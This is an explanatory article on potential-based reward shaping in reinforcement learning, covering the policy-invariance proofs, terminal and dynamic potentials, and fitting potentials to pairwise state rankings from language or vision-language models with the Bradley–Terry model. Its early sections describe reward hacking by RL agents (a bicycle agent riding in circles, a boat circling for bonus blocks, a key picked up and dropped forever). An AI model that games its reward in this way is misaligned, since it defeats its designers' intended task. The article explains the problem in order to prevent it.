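# Learning potential functions for reward shaping from pairwise rankings

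## What is a potential function, and why learn one from rankings?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Many tasks give reward only at the end, so an agent that has never reached the end has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds extra reward along the way, but badly chosen extra reward can change what the agent learns to do. The standard safeguard is to derive the extra reward from a potential function, which gives every state of the task a number estimating how promising that state is. Engineers have mostly written these functions by hand. More recently, researchers have fitted them to rankings. A person or an AI model repeatedly picks the better of two states, and a model fitted to those choices gives each state a number.

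### A key, a door and a goal

An agent starts on the left side of a small grid, where there is also a key. A wall with a locked door runs down the middle, and the goal is on the other side. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, ran experiments on tasks of this kind, one with a single locked door and a harder one with two. They placed the agent, the goal and the keys at random at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task).

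A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the agent's cell, the key's location (on the floor or in the agent's hands), whether the door is open, and the goal's location. The agent's cell alone is not enough, because standing in front of the door is more useful when the agent has the key. An action is anything the agent can do in one step, such as moving to a neighbouring cell, picking up or dropping the key, or unlocking the door. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

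The agent receives a reward after every action. The task reward, R, is the reward that defines what the agent is meant to achieve, before anything is added to it. In this grid, R is 1 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step. R is therefore a sparse reward, meaning it is zero almost everywhere.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over the episode with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

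return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal on its tenth action earns 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and one that needs twenty actions earns about 0.14. The discount therefore favours shorter routes without any explicit reward for speed. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state when following that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher expected return. Under an optimal policy, a state one step from the goal has value 1, one two steps away has value 0.9, and one three steps away has value 0.81.

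If the agent knew those values, it would only have to keep moving to states with higher ones. At the start it knows none of them, and a sparse reward provides very little information. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, point out that all failed attempts have the same total reward. An attempt in which the agent fetched the key and opened the door before time ran out scores zero, and so does one spent bumping into a wall. The agent has to complete the whole sequence of key, door and goal by chance before it sees any difference in reward, and then it has to work out which of its many actions mattered. In large systems this takes an enormous amount of experience. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give the example of OpenAI Five, a game-playing agent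 that played 180 years' worth of games for each day of training.

### How extra reward helps, and how it goes wrong

Suppose the designer of the grid gives the agent an extra reward of 0.1 whenever it picks up the key. An agent that wanders onto the key now gets a reward immediately and becomes more likely to go there again. This splits one long random search into two shorter ones, because once the agent regularly holds the key, a random walk is much more likely to find the door.

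But the agent can also drop the key. Suppose it stands on the key's cell, and the quickest way to finish takes ten actions, starting with picking up the key. Finishing earns 0.1 + 0.39 = 0.49. Picking up and dropping the key forever earns 0.1 on every other step, for a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.53. If the episode has no time limit, the optimal policy is now to stay there and keep picking up and dropping the key. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the same fault in a football-playing agent. If the designer rewards contact with the ball, the agent may learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of playing the match.

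In the classic example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent first to keep a bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. In their early experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the rest.

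Researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent exploits the reward function to get a high return through behaviour that the designer did not want. DeepMind (2020) describes a similar case with a boat-racing agent. The designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, so going in circles earned a higher return than finishing the race.

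The bicycle fault is easy to reproduce today. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. In one condition, they gave the agent a bonus for every step closer to the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. They calculated that an agent moving back and forth forever between two neighbouring cells, with six actions per cycle including turns, would collect a discounted bonus of about 2.0, of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs with this bonus. All the runs used one learning algorithm, so the result doesn't measure how often such bonuses fail in general, but it shows that the problem did not disappear with the methods of the 1990s.

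### The potential and the shaping term

In the bicycle experiment the agent gained from progress and lost nothing when it threw the progress away. A potential function, written Φ, supplies the missing half of the account. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the shaping term

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward R. Adding F to R in this way is potential-based reward shaping. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens the potential to a topographic map. On that picture the agent earns reward for climbing and pays for going downhill, and a walk that ends where it began has gained no height.

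The agent can loop between two states by picking up and dropping the key. In state A it stands on the key's cell with empty hands, and in state B it stands on the same cell holding the key. Let Φ(A) = 0.2, Φ(B) = 0.6 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, γ = 1.

| Move | Shaping term | Bonus for progress only |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, pick up the key | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 | +0.4 |
| B to A, drop the key | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 0 |
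| One lap | 0 | +0.4 |
| A hundred laps | 0 | +40 |

The potentials also cancel over longer loops, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. With γ below 1, the cancellation is not quite exact. One lap from A leaves (γ² − 1)Φ(A), which is −0.038 at γ = 0.9, a small loss in this example.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result, called policy invariance, that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to extra rewards that did not come from a potential.

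The result holds even when the potential Φ is poor (given a condition on how episodes end), so shaping does not make a bad policy optimal. A poor Φ can still steer the agent in the wrong direction for a long time while it learns. Whether shaping saves effort therefore depends on the quality of the potential, which someone has to supply.

### Why a potential is hard to write by hand

On a grid without walls, a potential that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal works well. It works badly on the key-and-door grid, where the cell in front of the locked door may be only a few cells from the goal and so gets a high potential. An agent that arrives there without the key has to turn back, and the shaping reward penalizes most of its steps toward the key. To fix this, the designer has to rate every state by the remaining route to the key, then the door, then the goal, which means more or less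 solving the task for the agent.

Walls and hazards alone can make straight-line distance a poor potential. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, a potential based on straight-line distance did not clearly speed up learning compared with the sparse reward alone. A potential based on the shortest walkable path did, but computing it took a complete map of the grid. They also cite a drone-navigation study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which the success rate at the highest flying speed was 0% with straight-line distance and 43.75% with shortest-path distance. That study did not use the exact shaping formula, so its evidence is more about distances than about potentials. A robot arm that has to open a drawer and sees only camera images may have no map for computing a path.

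People often know something useful about a task, but not as a number for each state. In one test task that Behboudian and colleagues used, the agent crosses a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the natural advice is "go right or down". This advice is about actions, whereas a potential of the kind defined above assigns a number to each state. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) had tried to learn a potential from such advice automatically. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this method could still change the optimal policy, and that once they corrected it, good advice no longer made learning faster. They conclude more generally that a person may find it difficult or even impossible to express advice as a potential.

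### Comparing states in place of scoring them

It is much easier for people to say which of two states is closer to the goal than to rate each state from 0 to 100. To rate states, a person has to invent a scale and apply it consistently to thousands of them. It is hard to say, for example, whether a state where the agent has the key but the door is still closed should get 40 or 60. But if the agent stands on the same cell in two states and holds the key in only one, that state is obviously closer to the goal.

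An answer of this kind is a pairwise judgement, a choice between two items. It is also ordinal, meaning that it ranks the items without measuring the distance between them. An annotator, the person or AI model that makes the choice, may be certain that holding the key is better than not holding it but have no idea whether it is worth 0.1 or 0.4. The judgement doesn't provide these sizes, so they have to come from another source. The usual procedure is to fit a model that gives each state a score, u, with states that win their comparisons tending to score higher. The Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices.

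The evidence here on how much easier it is to compare than to score concerns AI annotators. Klissarov and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of getting rewards from language models. According to Müller and Kudenko's summary, asking a model directly for a numerical reward missed the nuances of more complex environments, while learning a reward from the model's preferences worked best of the approaches tried, although the learned rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. This result does not settle the question for human annotators, for whom the argument above rests on intuition.

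People were the original annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training an accurate model takes a great many rankings, so researchers turned to AI models to reduce the human effort. Lin and colleagues gave language models a written description of the grid, a task such as "Go to the green goal" and two consecutive states, and asked them to rank the states. This requires translating the states into text, which is simple for a grid but laborious for a robot. Müller and Kudenko avoid the translation by using a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The model receives two camera images and a short description of the goal, and either selects the better image or indicates no preference.

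The answers are noisy. On the grid with one locked door, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked 98% of state pairs correctly, while the much smaller Llama-3 8B ranked only 54% correctly, barely better than chance. When an annotator gives contradictory answers about the same pair of states, the answers can cancel out, leaving the two states with nearly equal scores and the agent with little or no guidance between them. The fitted score can be used in training in two ways. Lin and colleagues use the difference in score between successive states as the agent's whole reward, while Müller and Kudenko turn the score into a potential and add the shaping term to a task reward.

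## Why does potential-based shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged?

On the key's cell, the agent gained nothing by picking up and dropping the key, because dropping it lost the reward earned by picking it up. The theorem of Ng and colleagues extends this result from loops to everything an agent can do. It concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. Each consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ and transition dynamics, which are the probabilities of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state.

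According to the theorem, two tasks have the same optimal policies if they differ only in that one has reward R and the other has reward R + F, where F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The result has two short proofs. One adds up the shaping terms along a path, which makes the required conditions easy to see. The other uses the values of individual actions and also covers policies that are good but not optimal.

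### Adding up the shaping terms

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. It receives three shaping terms, and the return multiplies the second by γ and the third by γ²:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), and all that remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call a sum that collapses like this telescoping. For a path of T steps it gives

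shaped return = return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term, γᵀΦ(s_T), depends on where the agent ends up. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, γᵀ shrinks this term towards zero. Shaping then changes every policy's return by −Φ(s₀), so the optimal policy stays the same. When actions have random outcomes, the equation holds for each possible path, and so for the average over paths.

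This is why even a poor potential is safe: nothing in the argument depends on Φ being a sensible estimate.

### Comparing single actions

The second proof uses Q∗(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q∗. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits each one into the next reward and everything after it:

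Q∗(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q∗(s', a')]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s', and the maximum is over the next action a'. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the average. Since Φ(s') is the same whichever action comes next, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

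This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q∗ − Φ in the place of the Q-values. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards and potentials, the equation has only one bounded solution, so

Q∗_shaped(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any one state, shaping changes the value of every action by the same amount. Suppose the agent stands on the key's cell, where picking up the key is worth 0.39 and walking away first is worth 0.31. If that state has potential 0.2, the shaped values are 0.19 and 0.11, and picking up the key is still better by 0.08.

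Ng and colleagues' identity holds for any fixed policy, including the optimal one. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum in the shaped task therefore falls 0.05 short in the original task too. The identity also implies that if Φ(s) equals V∗(s), the optimal value of the state, then the optimal value in the shaped task is zero everywhere. The agent no longer has to work out the long-term consequences of its actions, because the immediate shaped reward already reflects them. Ng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for potentials that approximate V∗.

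### Why other bonuses carry no such guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward for transitions that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy optimal.

A bonus that does not come from a potential can change the optimal policy under some transition dynamics and leave it unchanged under others. The bonus of 0.1 for picking up the key does not come from any potential, but it does no harm if the agent cannot drop the key once it has it. The agent needs the key to finish, and reaching the key as early as possible also lets the agent finish as early as possible. If the agent can drop the key, the same bonus makes it optimal to pick up and drop the key forever, as in the earlier example.

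In this sense, the converse holds "under arbitrary transition dynamics". The designer has to fix F without knowing where the actions lead, so F has to preserve the optimal policy under any dynamics, and only potential-based terms do. A designer who knows the dynamics exactly has more freedom in choosing F. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

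Most designers know only part of the dynamics. The original converse assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, so an agent in a grid might jump through a wall to the goal. Someone who builds a grid knows that this cannot happen, and may be unsure only of where the walls are or how reliably the agent moves. That knowledge rules out many possible dynamics, and some bonuses that are not potential-based might leave the optimal policy unchanged under all those that remain.

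Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that this partial knowledge usually does not help. They represent a task as a transition graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each move that might be possible. A potential assigns a number to each node, and a reward assigns a number to each arrow. In physics, the gradient of a potential is the rate at which it changes from place to place. Jenner and colleagues define a discounted version for graphs, in which the gradient along an arrow from s to s' is the shaping term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Calculating the return is like adding up a force along a route, and the sum of the shaping terms telescopes much as the work done against gravity depends only on where a route starts and ends.

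Their converse assumes much less than a graph in which every state connects to every other. Whenever a state has arrows to two different next states, there must be two different actions, one that can lead to each. They call these distinguishing actions. A grid in which the agent chooses its direction meets this condition. The condition fails where a single action, such as throwing a die, leads to several states and the agent cannot influence which.

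The proof is short enough to follow in words. Suppose that adding F never changes the optimal policies, whatever the task reward is. This must also be true when the task reward is zero everywhere, and in that case all policies are equally good. So all policies must earn the same return from F alone. Now take two endless paths from the same state, and choose dynamics in which the agent can follow either of them with certainty. (Distinguishing actions ensure that such dynamics exist.) Both paths must collect the same discounted total of F. Each state therefore has a single total, no matter which path the agent takes from it, and Φ(s) can be defined as minus that total. The total from s is F for the first move plus γ times the total from s', so

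−Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s')

and hence F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). An extra reward that is safe for every reward function and all dynamics on the graph was a potential-based term all along.

### Bounded potentials and a matching discount

In a task that never ends, the guarantee requires γᵀΦ(s_T) to approach zero as T grows. It does if the potential is bounded, meaning it stays between two fixed numbers. A potential over finitely many states is always bounded, so this condition can fail only when the state space is infinite.

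Shaping can change which policies are optimal if the potential is unbounded. Suppose an endless corridor has no task reward, γ = 0.9, and the potential is 1 in the first cell and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with every cell to the right. An agent that starts in the first cell and walks right forever gets a shaping term of 0.9 × (1/0.9) − 1 = 0 on its first step and 0 on every later one. An agent that stays in the first cell gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −1. The two policies are equally good without shaping, but walking right is better with it. Jenner and colleagues construct a similar case on the whole numbers, and for this reason they state their main result for bounded potentials.

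The shaping term must use the same discount factor γ as the return. If the designer uses a different factor γ', each shaping term equals the correct one plus (γ' − γ)Φ(s'). When γ' is larger than γ and the potentials are positive, the agent gets extra reward for every step it spends in a high-potential state, which can make it better to stay there than to finish. Leaving γ out, as Lin and colleagues do in their score-difference reward, amounts to setting γ' = 1.

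### What the final state is worth

Many tasks end at some finite time T, which leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the shaped return. Different policies may end in different states or at different times, so this term can change which policy is best.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states, which are states where the episode stops. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The agent can reach either in one step from a starting state with potential 0, so it should choose the second. Shaping changes the rewards to 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the first for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10.

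Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this problem. Grześ had earlier suggested making the whole shaping term zero on the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one state, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum. With a terminal potential of zero, the last shaping term is 0 − Φ(s), where s is the state just before the episode ends. This term cancels the potential that the agent received on the way to s, so it is not a penalty for finishing from a promising state.

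The rule also covers episodes that stop at a time limit, because the state reached when time runs out is then the final one. It applies to that state only in the episode that stops there, so the state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

This condition is easy to miss, and Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) miss it in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. They ask a language model to score how far an agent has progressed and use the score as a potential. They claim the scores can be "arbitrarily wrong" at any individual state without changing the set of optimal policies. Their proof applies the telescoping argument to a task that never ends and allows any bounded function as the potential.

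Hounwanou and colleagues checked the claim numerically on a task with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor γ = 0.9. Moving forward takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ with no reward, then from s₁ to s₂ with a reward of 1, where the episode ends. The other action, "stay", gives a reward of −0.1 and puts the agent in s₀. The best policy is to move forward twice, which gives a discounted return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 from s₀. They tried four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward, and the best policy was the same each time.

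One of the four potentials was 1 in every state. Its reported optimal shaped value is 0.71, which is 0.90 + 0.81 × 1 − 1. The 0.81 × 1 term is γ²Φ(s₂), so the terminal state kept its potential of 1. With a terminal potential of zero, the value would have been −0.10. The nonzero terminal potential was harmless here because a positive potential at the end adds to the agent's incentive to finish.

A negative potential has the opposite effect. Set Φ = −3 in every state, including the terminal one. Each step then has a shaping term of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3, and the agent collects it for as long as the episode lasts. Three policies are worth comparing:

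| Policy | No shaping | Φ = −3 everywhere | Φ = −3, but 0 at the terminal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward twice, to the goal | 0.90 | 1.47 | 3.90 |
| Back and forth between s₀ and s₁ | −0.47 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| "Stay" in s₀ forever | −1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The goal is worth 0.90 + 0.81 × (−3) + 3 = 1.47 in the middle column. An agent that goes back and forth loses 0.1 on every second step, or 0.09 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.47 in total, but gains 0.3 on every step, or 3 in total. Its return is therefore 2.53, so the optimal policy is now to avoid the goal. With a terminal potential of zero, the goal is worth 0.90 + 3 = 3.90, which exceeds the value of the other policies by the same margin as without shaping. For constant potentials, the optimal policy changes when the constant is below about −1.70.

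The proof assumed an endless task. To satisfy that assumption, the designer can treat the end as a state that the agent never leaves and keep adding the shaping term there. With Φ = −3, this adds 0.3 per step from the third step on, for a discounted sum of 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, which raises the total from 1.47 to 3.90. Setting the terminal potential to zero has the same effect and is simpler.

Hounwanou and colleagues would not get a potential of −3, because their language model gives scores between 0 and 1. But positive scores can cause the same kind of failure when an episode can end in more than one way. Suppose the model gives a score of 1 to stepping into lava, which ends the episode, and 0 to reaching the goal. If the lava is two steps away and the goal is ten, the leftover makes the lava worth 0.81, while the goal is worth 0.39.

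### Potentials that change during training

So far, Φ has been a fixed function. A potential learned from rankings is usually not fixed, because the model that produces it is fitted again as new rankings come in. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that earlier proofs assumed an unchanging potential, and they extend the result to potentials that vary over time. Their shaping term is

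F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the version of the potential in use at time t. When the agent arrives in a state, the term adds that state's potential as it stands at that moment. When the agent leaves, the term subtracts the same number, even if the potential has been updated in the meantime. The sum therefore telescopes as before, and for an endless task with bounded potentials only −Φ₀(s₀) is left.

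A careless implementation computes both potentials with the latest version. Say the agent arrives in a state with potential 0.6, an update lowers it to 0.2, and the agent leaves. It has received 0.6 and paid back 0.2, so it keeps 0.4 (discounted) that has nothing to do with the task. In general, each update while the agent is in state sₜ leaves behind

γᵗ × (potential on arrival − potential on departure)

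Storing the number from the arrival and reusing it at the departure avoids this.

Many learning algorithms also store old transitions and train on them repeatedly. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) distinguishes two ways of updating the rewards stored with these transitions. Recomputing only the arrival potential with a newer version of the potential function breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both potentials with the current version gives a valid shaping term for a fixed potential, but the agent then faces a series of slightly different tasks as the potential changes. Each task has the same optimal policies as the original, though the theorem does not cover how well an agent learns when its rewards keep changing.

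Bahrpeyma also cautions against overclaiming when updates to the potential depend on the agent's own learning. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, adding time to the state description is enough. If it depends on the agent's current policy or past experience, the state description must include those too, and a guarantee for that much larger problem does not automatically carry over to the original task.

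The potential also must not depend on the agent's action. If Φ rates pairs of states and actions, the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which the agent can influence through its first action. Harutyunyan and colleagues used potentials that depended on both the action and the time, and Behboudian and colleagues found that this method could change the optimal policy.

### A language model with changing subgoals

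The same kind of leftover appears in the method of Hounwanou and colleagues, for a reason unrelated to terminal states. In their system a language model first writes a plan, such as "go to the key", "unlock the door", "go to the goal". The potential Φ(s, g) is the model's score for how close state s is to completing the current subgoal g. Their shaping term is

F = γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g)

with the old subgoal in both potentials. If the move completes g, the system switches to the next subgoal, and the following shaping term subtracts the score of s' for the new subgoal. The number added on arrival and the number subtracted on departure now belong to different subgoals. Writing gₜ for the subgoal at time t and adding up all the terms gives

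−Φ(s₀, g₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T, g_T₋₁) + Σ γᵗ[Φ(sₜ, gₜ₋₁) − Φ(sₜ, gₜ)]

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. Each bracket is zero as long as the subgoal stays the same. When the agent completes a subgoal, the old score is close to 1 and the new one may be close to 0, so the bracket is a bonus of nearly 1 for completing the subgoal. This bonus can change the optimal policy if the plan contains a useless step.

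Suppose the goal is ten actions away, and going there directly is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The language model has put a pointless errand first in the plan. The agent can complete the errand with its fourth action, but then needs sixteen actions in total to reach the goal. Without the leftover, this detour is worth 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. With scores of exactly 1 and 0, the leftover adds 0.9⁴, or 0.66, bringing the detour to 0.86. (The starting potential is the same for both routes, and the terminal potential is zero.) The detour is now the better route because of the language model's mistake, and the method was supposed to prevent such mistakes from changing the optimal policy.

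The corrected term uses the new subgoal g' on arrival:

F = γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g)

This is ordinary potential-based shaping with the pair (s, g) as the state. The agent already receives both parts as input, so the correction requires no other change to the system. The terms cancel along every path, whatever rule the system uses to switch subgoals, so the direct route is best again.

The corrected form penalizes the agent for completing a subgoal, because the score then falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score removes the drop, since the potential then goes from just under 1 to about 1.

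A language model may also score the same state and subgoal differently when asked twice. Hounwanou and colleagues estimate that shaping takes about two model calls per step, which suggests that they score each state on arrival and again on departure. If the errors in the two scores are independent and come from the same distribution, they cancel on average and only make the reward noisier. Reusing the first score avoids this extra noise and one of the two calls.

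The central claim is right if the terminal potential is zero and the corrected term is used. A language model's scores can then be wrong in any state, by any bounded amount, without changing the optimal policies. The published experiments could not have exposed the problem with subgoals. The three-state task has no subgoals, and Hounwanou and colleagues switched the shaping off in the key-and-door grid experiment because their computer was too slow to run the language model at every step. The agent also never advanced to a second subgoal in that experiment's three training runs, because the language model worded its plans differently from the phrases that the completion check required.

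### An unchanged optimum can still be hard to find

The three-state task also shows how a poor potential can mislead an agent while it learns. If Φ(s₁) = −20 and the other two potentials are 0, the first move forward gives a reward of −18 and the second gives 21. Their discounted sum is −18 + 0.9 × 21 = 0.90, the same as without shaping. But an agent that has tried each action once in s₀ has received −18 for moving forward and −0.1 for staying. It will tend to stay until random exploration has taken it forward often enough to discover the reward that follows. If it chooses at random one time in ten, it moves forward from s₀ about once in twenty steps.

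Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. The damage is described as limited in lecture slides from Brown University (2024) because the optimal policy is unchanged, but this helps only if training goes on long enough. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several basic learning algorithms, shaping affects learning in the same way as using the potential for the agent's initial Q-values. With these algorithms, an agent given a bad potential must therefore correct a bad initial estimate.

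Training always stops after a finite number of steps, and large tasks need neural networks that can only approximate the values in the proofs. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem doesn't cover how the agent behaves during a finite training run or how changing rewards interact with these approximations.

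## How is a potential function fitted to pairwise rankings?

A useful potential is higher in more promising states. Learning one from rankings takes five steps: collect states, choose pairs of them, ask an annotator which state in each pair is better, fit a network that scores each state, and turn the scores into a potential.

### From camera images to a potential

Müller and Kudenko apply this procedure to a simulated robot arm, with tasks such as opening a drawer. The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without guidance, while the program stores camera images of the states it reaches. The program then picks pairs of these images at random.

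They ask the vision-language model what the two images have in common, how the images differ with respect to the goal, and which one achieves it better. The model outputs 0 for the first image, 1 for the second and −1 for no difference. Lin and colleagues ask their language models whether the transition from the first state to the second is good. One of their prompts includes an example in which a leaning pole swings upright and the answer is yes.

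The program should vary the order of the two states, because the model comparing them may favor one position. Ovis2, which Müller and Kudenko used for four of their tasks, chose the second image in 81% to 94% of test comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

In the fourth step, a neural network learns to take in a state (here, an image) and return its score u. Müller and Kudenko then compute the potential as

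Φ(s) = 0.9 × sig(u(s)), and Φ(s) = 0 if s is terminal

where sig(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so an agent that finishes the task still gets a positive reward for the last step.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

To learn scores from choices, the network needs a rule that connects the two. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one:

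P(a above b) = sig(u(a) − u(b))

Two states with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. A state that scores 1 higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

The model assumes that odds multiply. If the odds that an annotator prefers b to a are 3 to 1, and the odds that they prefer c to b are 2 to 1, then the odds that they prefer c to a must be 6 to 1. The best-known alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits.

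Let n(a, b) be the number of times the annotator ranked a above b. The cross-entropy loss, summed over all compared pairs, is

L = −Σ [n(a, b) log P(a above b) + n(b, a) log P(b above a)]

Each answer adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. An answer with a predicted probability of 88% adds 0.13, while the opposite answer would add 2.13. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

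The derivative of log sig(x) is 1 − sig(x). When u(a) rises, each win of a over b therefore lowers the loss at the rate 1 − P(a above b), and each defeat raises it at the rate P(a above b). Adding these up, with m(a, b) for the total number of comparisons between a and b, gives

∂L/∂u(a) = −Σ [n(a, b) − m(a, b) P(a above b)]

where the sum runs over all states b that the annotator compared with a. The first term in the bracket counts the wins that a actually had, and the second counts the wins that the model predicts. Training thus raises the score of a state that won more often than predicted and lowers the score of one that won less often. At the minimum, the two numbers agree for every state:

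observed wins of a = predicted wins of a

Hamilton and colleagues call this the "retrodictive criterion". The loss is convex in the scores, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum when every state has its own freely adjustable score.

A network computes every state's score with the same weights, so a change that corrects one state's score also moves the scores of similar states, and a state's predicted wins may not exactly match its observed wins. Because the weights are shared, the network can also score states that the annotator never saw and average out some of the annotator's mistakes. In Lin and colleagues' test on the grid with one locked door, Llama-3 70B ranked 89% of state pairs correctly, and the network fitted to its rankings ordered 97% correctly. Accuracy rose from 65% to 74% with Mixtral, another language model, but by only one percentage point with Llama-3 8B, because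 its near-random answers contained little signal.

### One pair of states

Suppose the annotator compares only a and b, many times, and ranks a higher in a share c of the answers. This share is the confidence. The gradient condition requires the predicted share to equal c, so sig(u(a) − u(b)) = c. Solving for the gap gives

u(a) − u(b) = log(c / (1 − c))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the confidence.

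| Confidence c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Lin and colleagues describe the gap as "proportional to the confidence", which is not quite right. The gap is zero when the confidence c is 0.5, and it grows more as c rises from 0.9 to 0.99 than as c rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It is roughly proportional to c − 0.5 when c is close to 0.5. Their main theoretical result, that the scores of two states approach each other as the answers become evenly split, does not depend on the gap being proportional to the confidence.

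Under this formula, the size of the gap between two states' scores depends on how often the annotator contradicts itself, even though each answer gives only an order. A large gap means the annotator almost always gave the same answer, which may happen because one state is far ahead or because a small difference is easy to see. If holding the key is obvious in the image but distance to the door is hard to judge, picking up the key gets a large gap even if it saves only one action.

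The gaps depend on the loss function. Müller and Kudenko also tried the mean absolute error, where the loss for each answer is 1 minus its predicted probability. For a single pair with predicted probability p, the average loss is c(1 − p) + (1 − c)p. This is linear in p, so for any c above 0.5 the loss is lowest at p = 1. A 51% majority therefore pushes the gap as far as a 99% majority does, and the log-odds formula no longer holds. In their experiments, both losses led to similar learning speeds.

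### A corridor of four cells

A corridor has four cells in a row, with the goal just beyond cell 4. An annotator compares each pair of neighbouring cells ten times. It ranks cell 2 above cell 1 eight times, cell 3 above cell 2 seven times, and cell 4 above cell 3 nine times.

Since the comparisons form a chain, the single-pair formula gives each gap separately: log(8/2) = 1.39, log(7/3) = 0.85 and log(9/1) = 2.20. Setting the score of cell 1 to zero and adding up the gaps gives the other scores.

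| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 2 of 10 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Scores with u(1) = 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.23 | 4.43 |
| Potential from these scores | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Scores with an average of 0 | −2.01 | −0.63 | 0.22 | 2.42 |
| Potential from these scores | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

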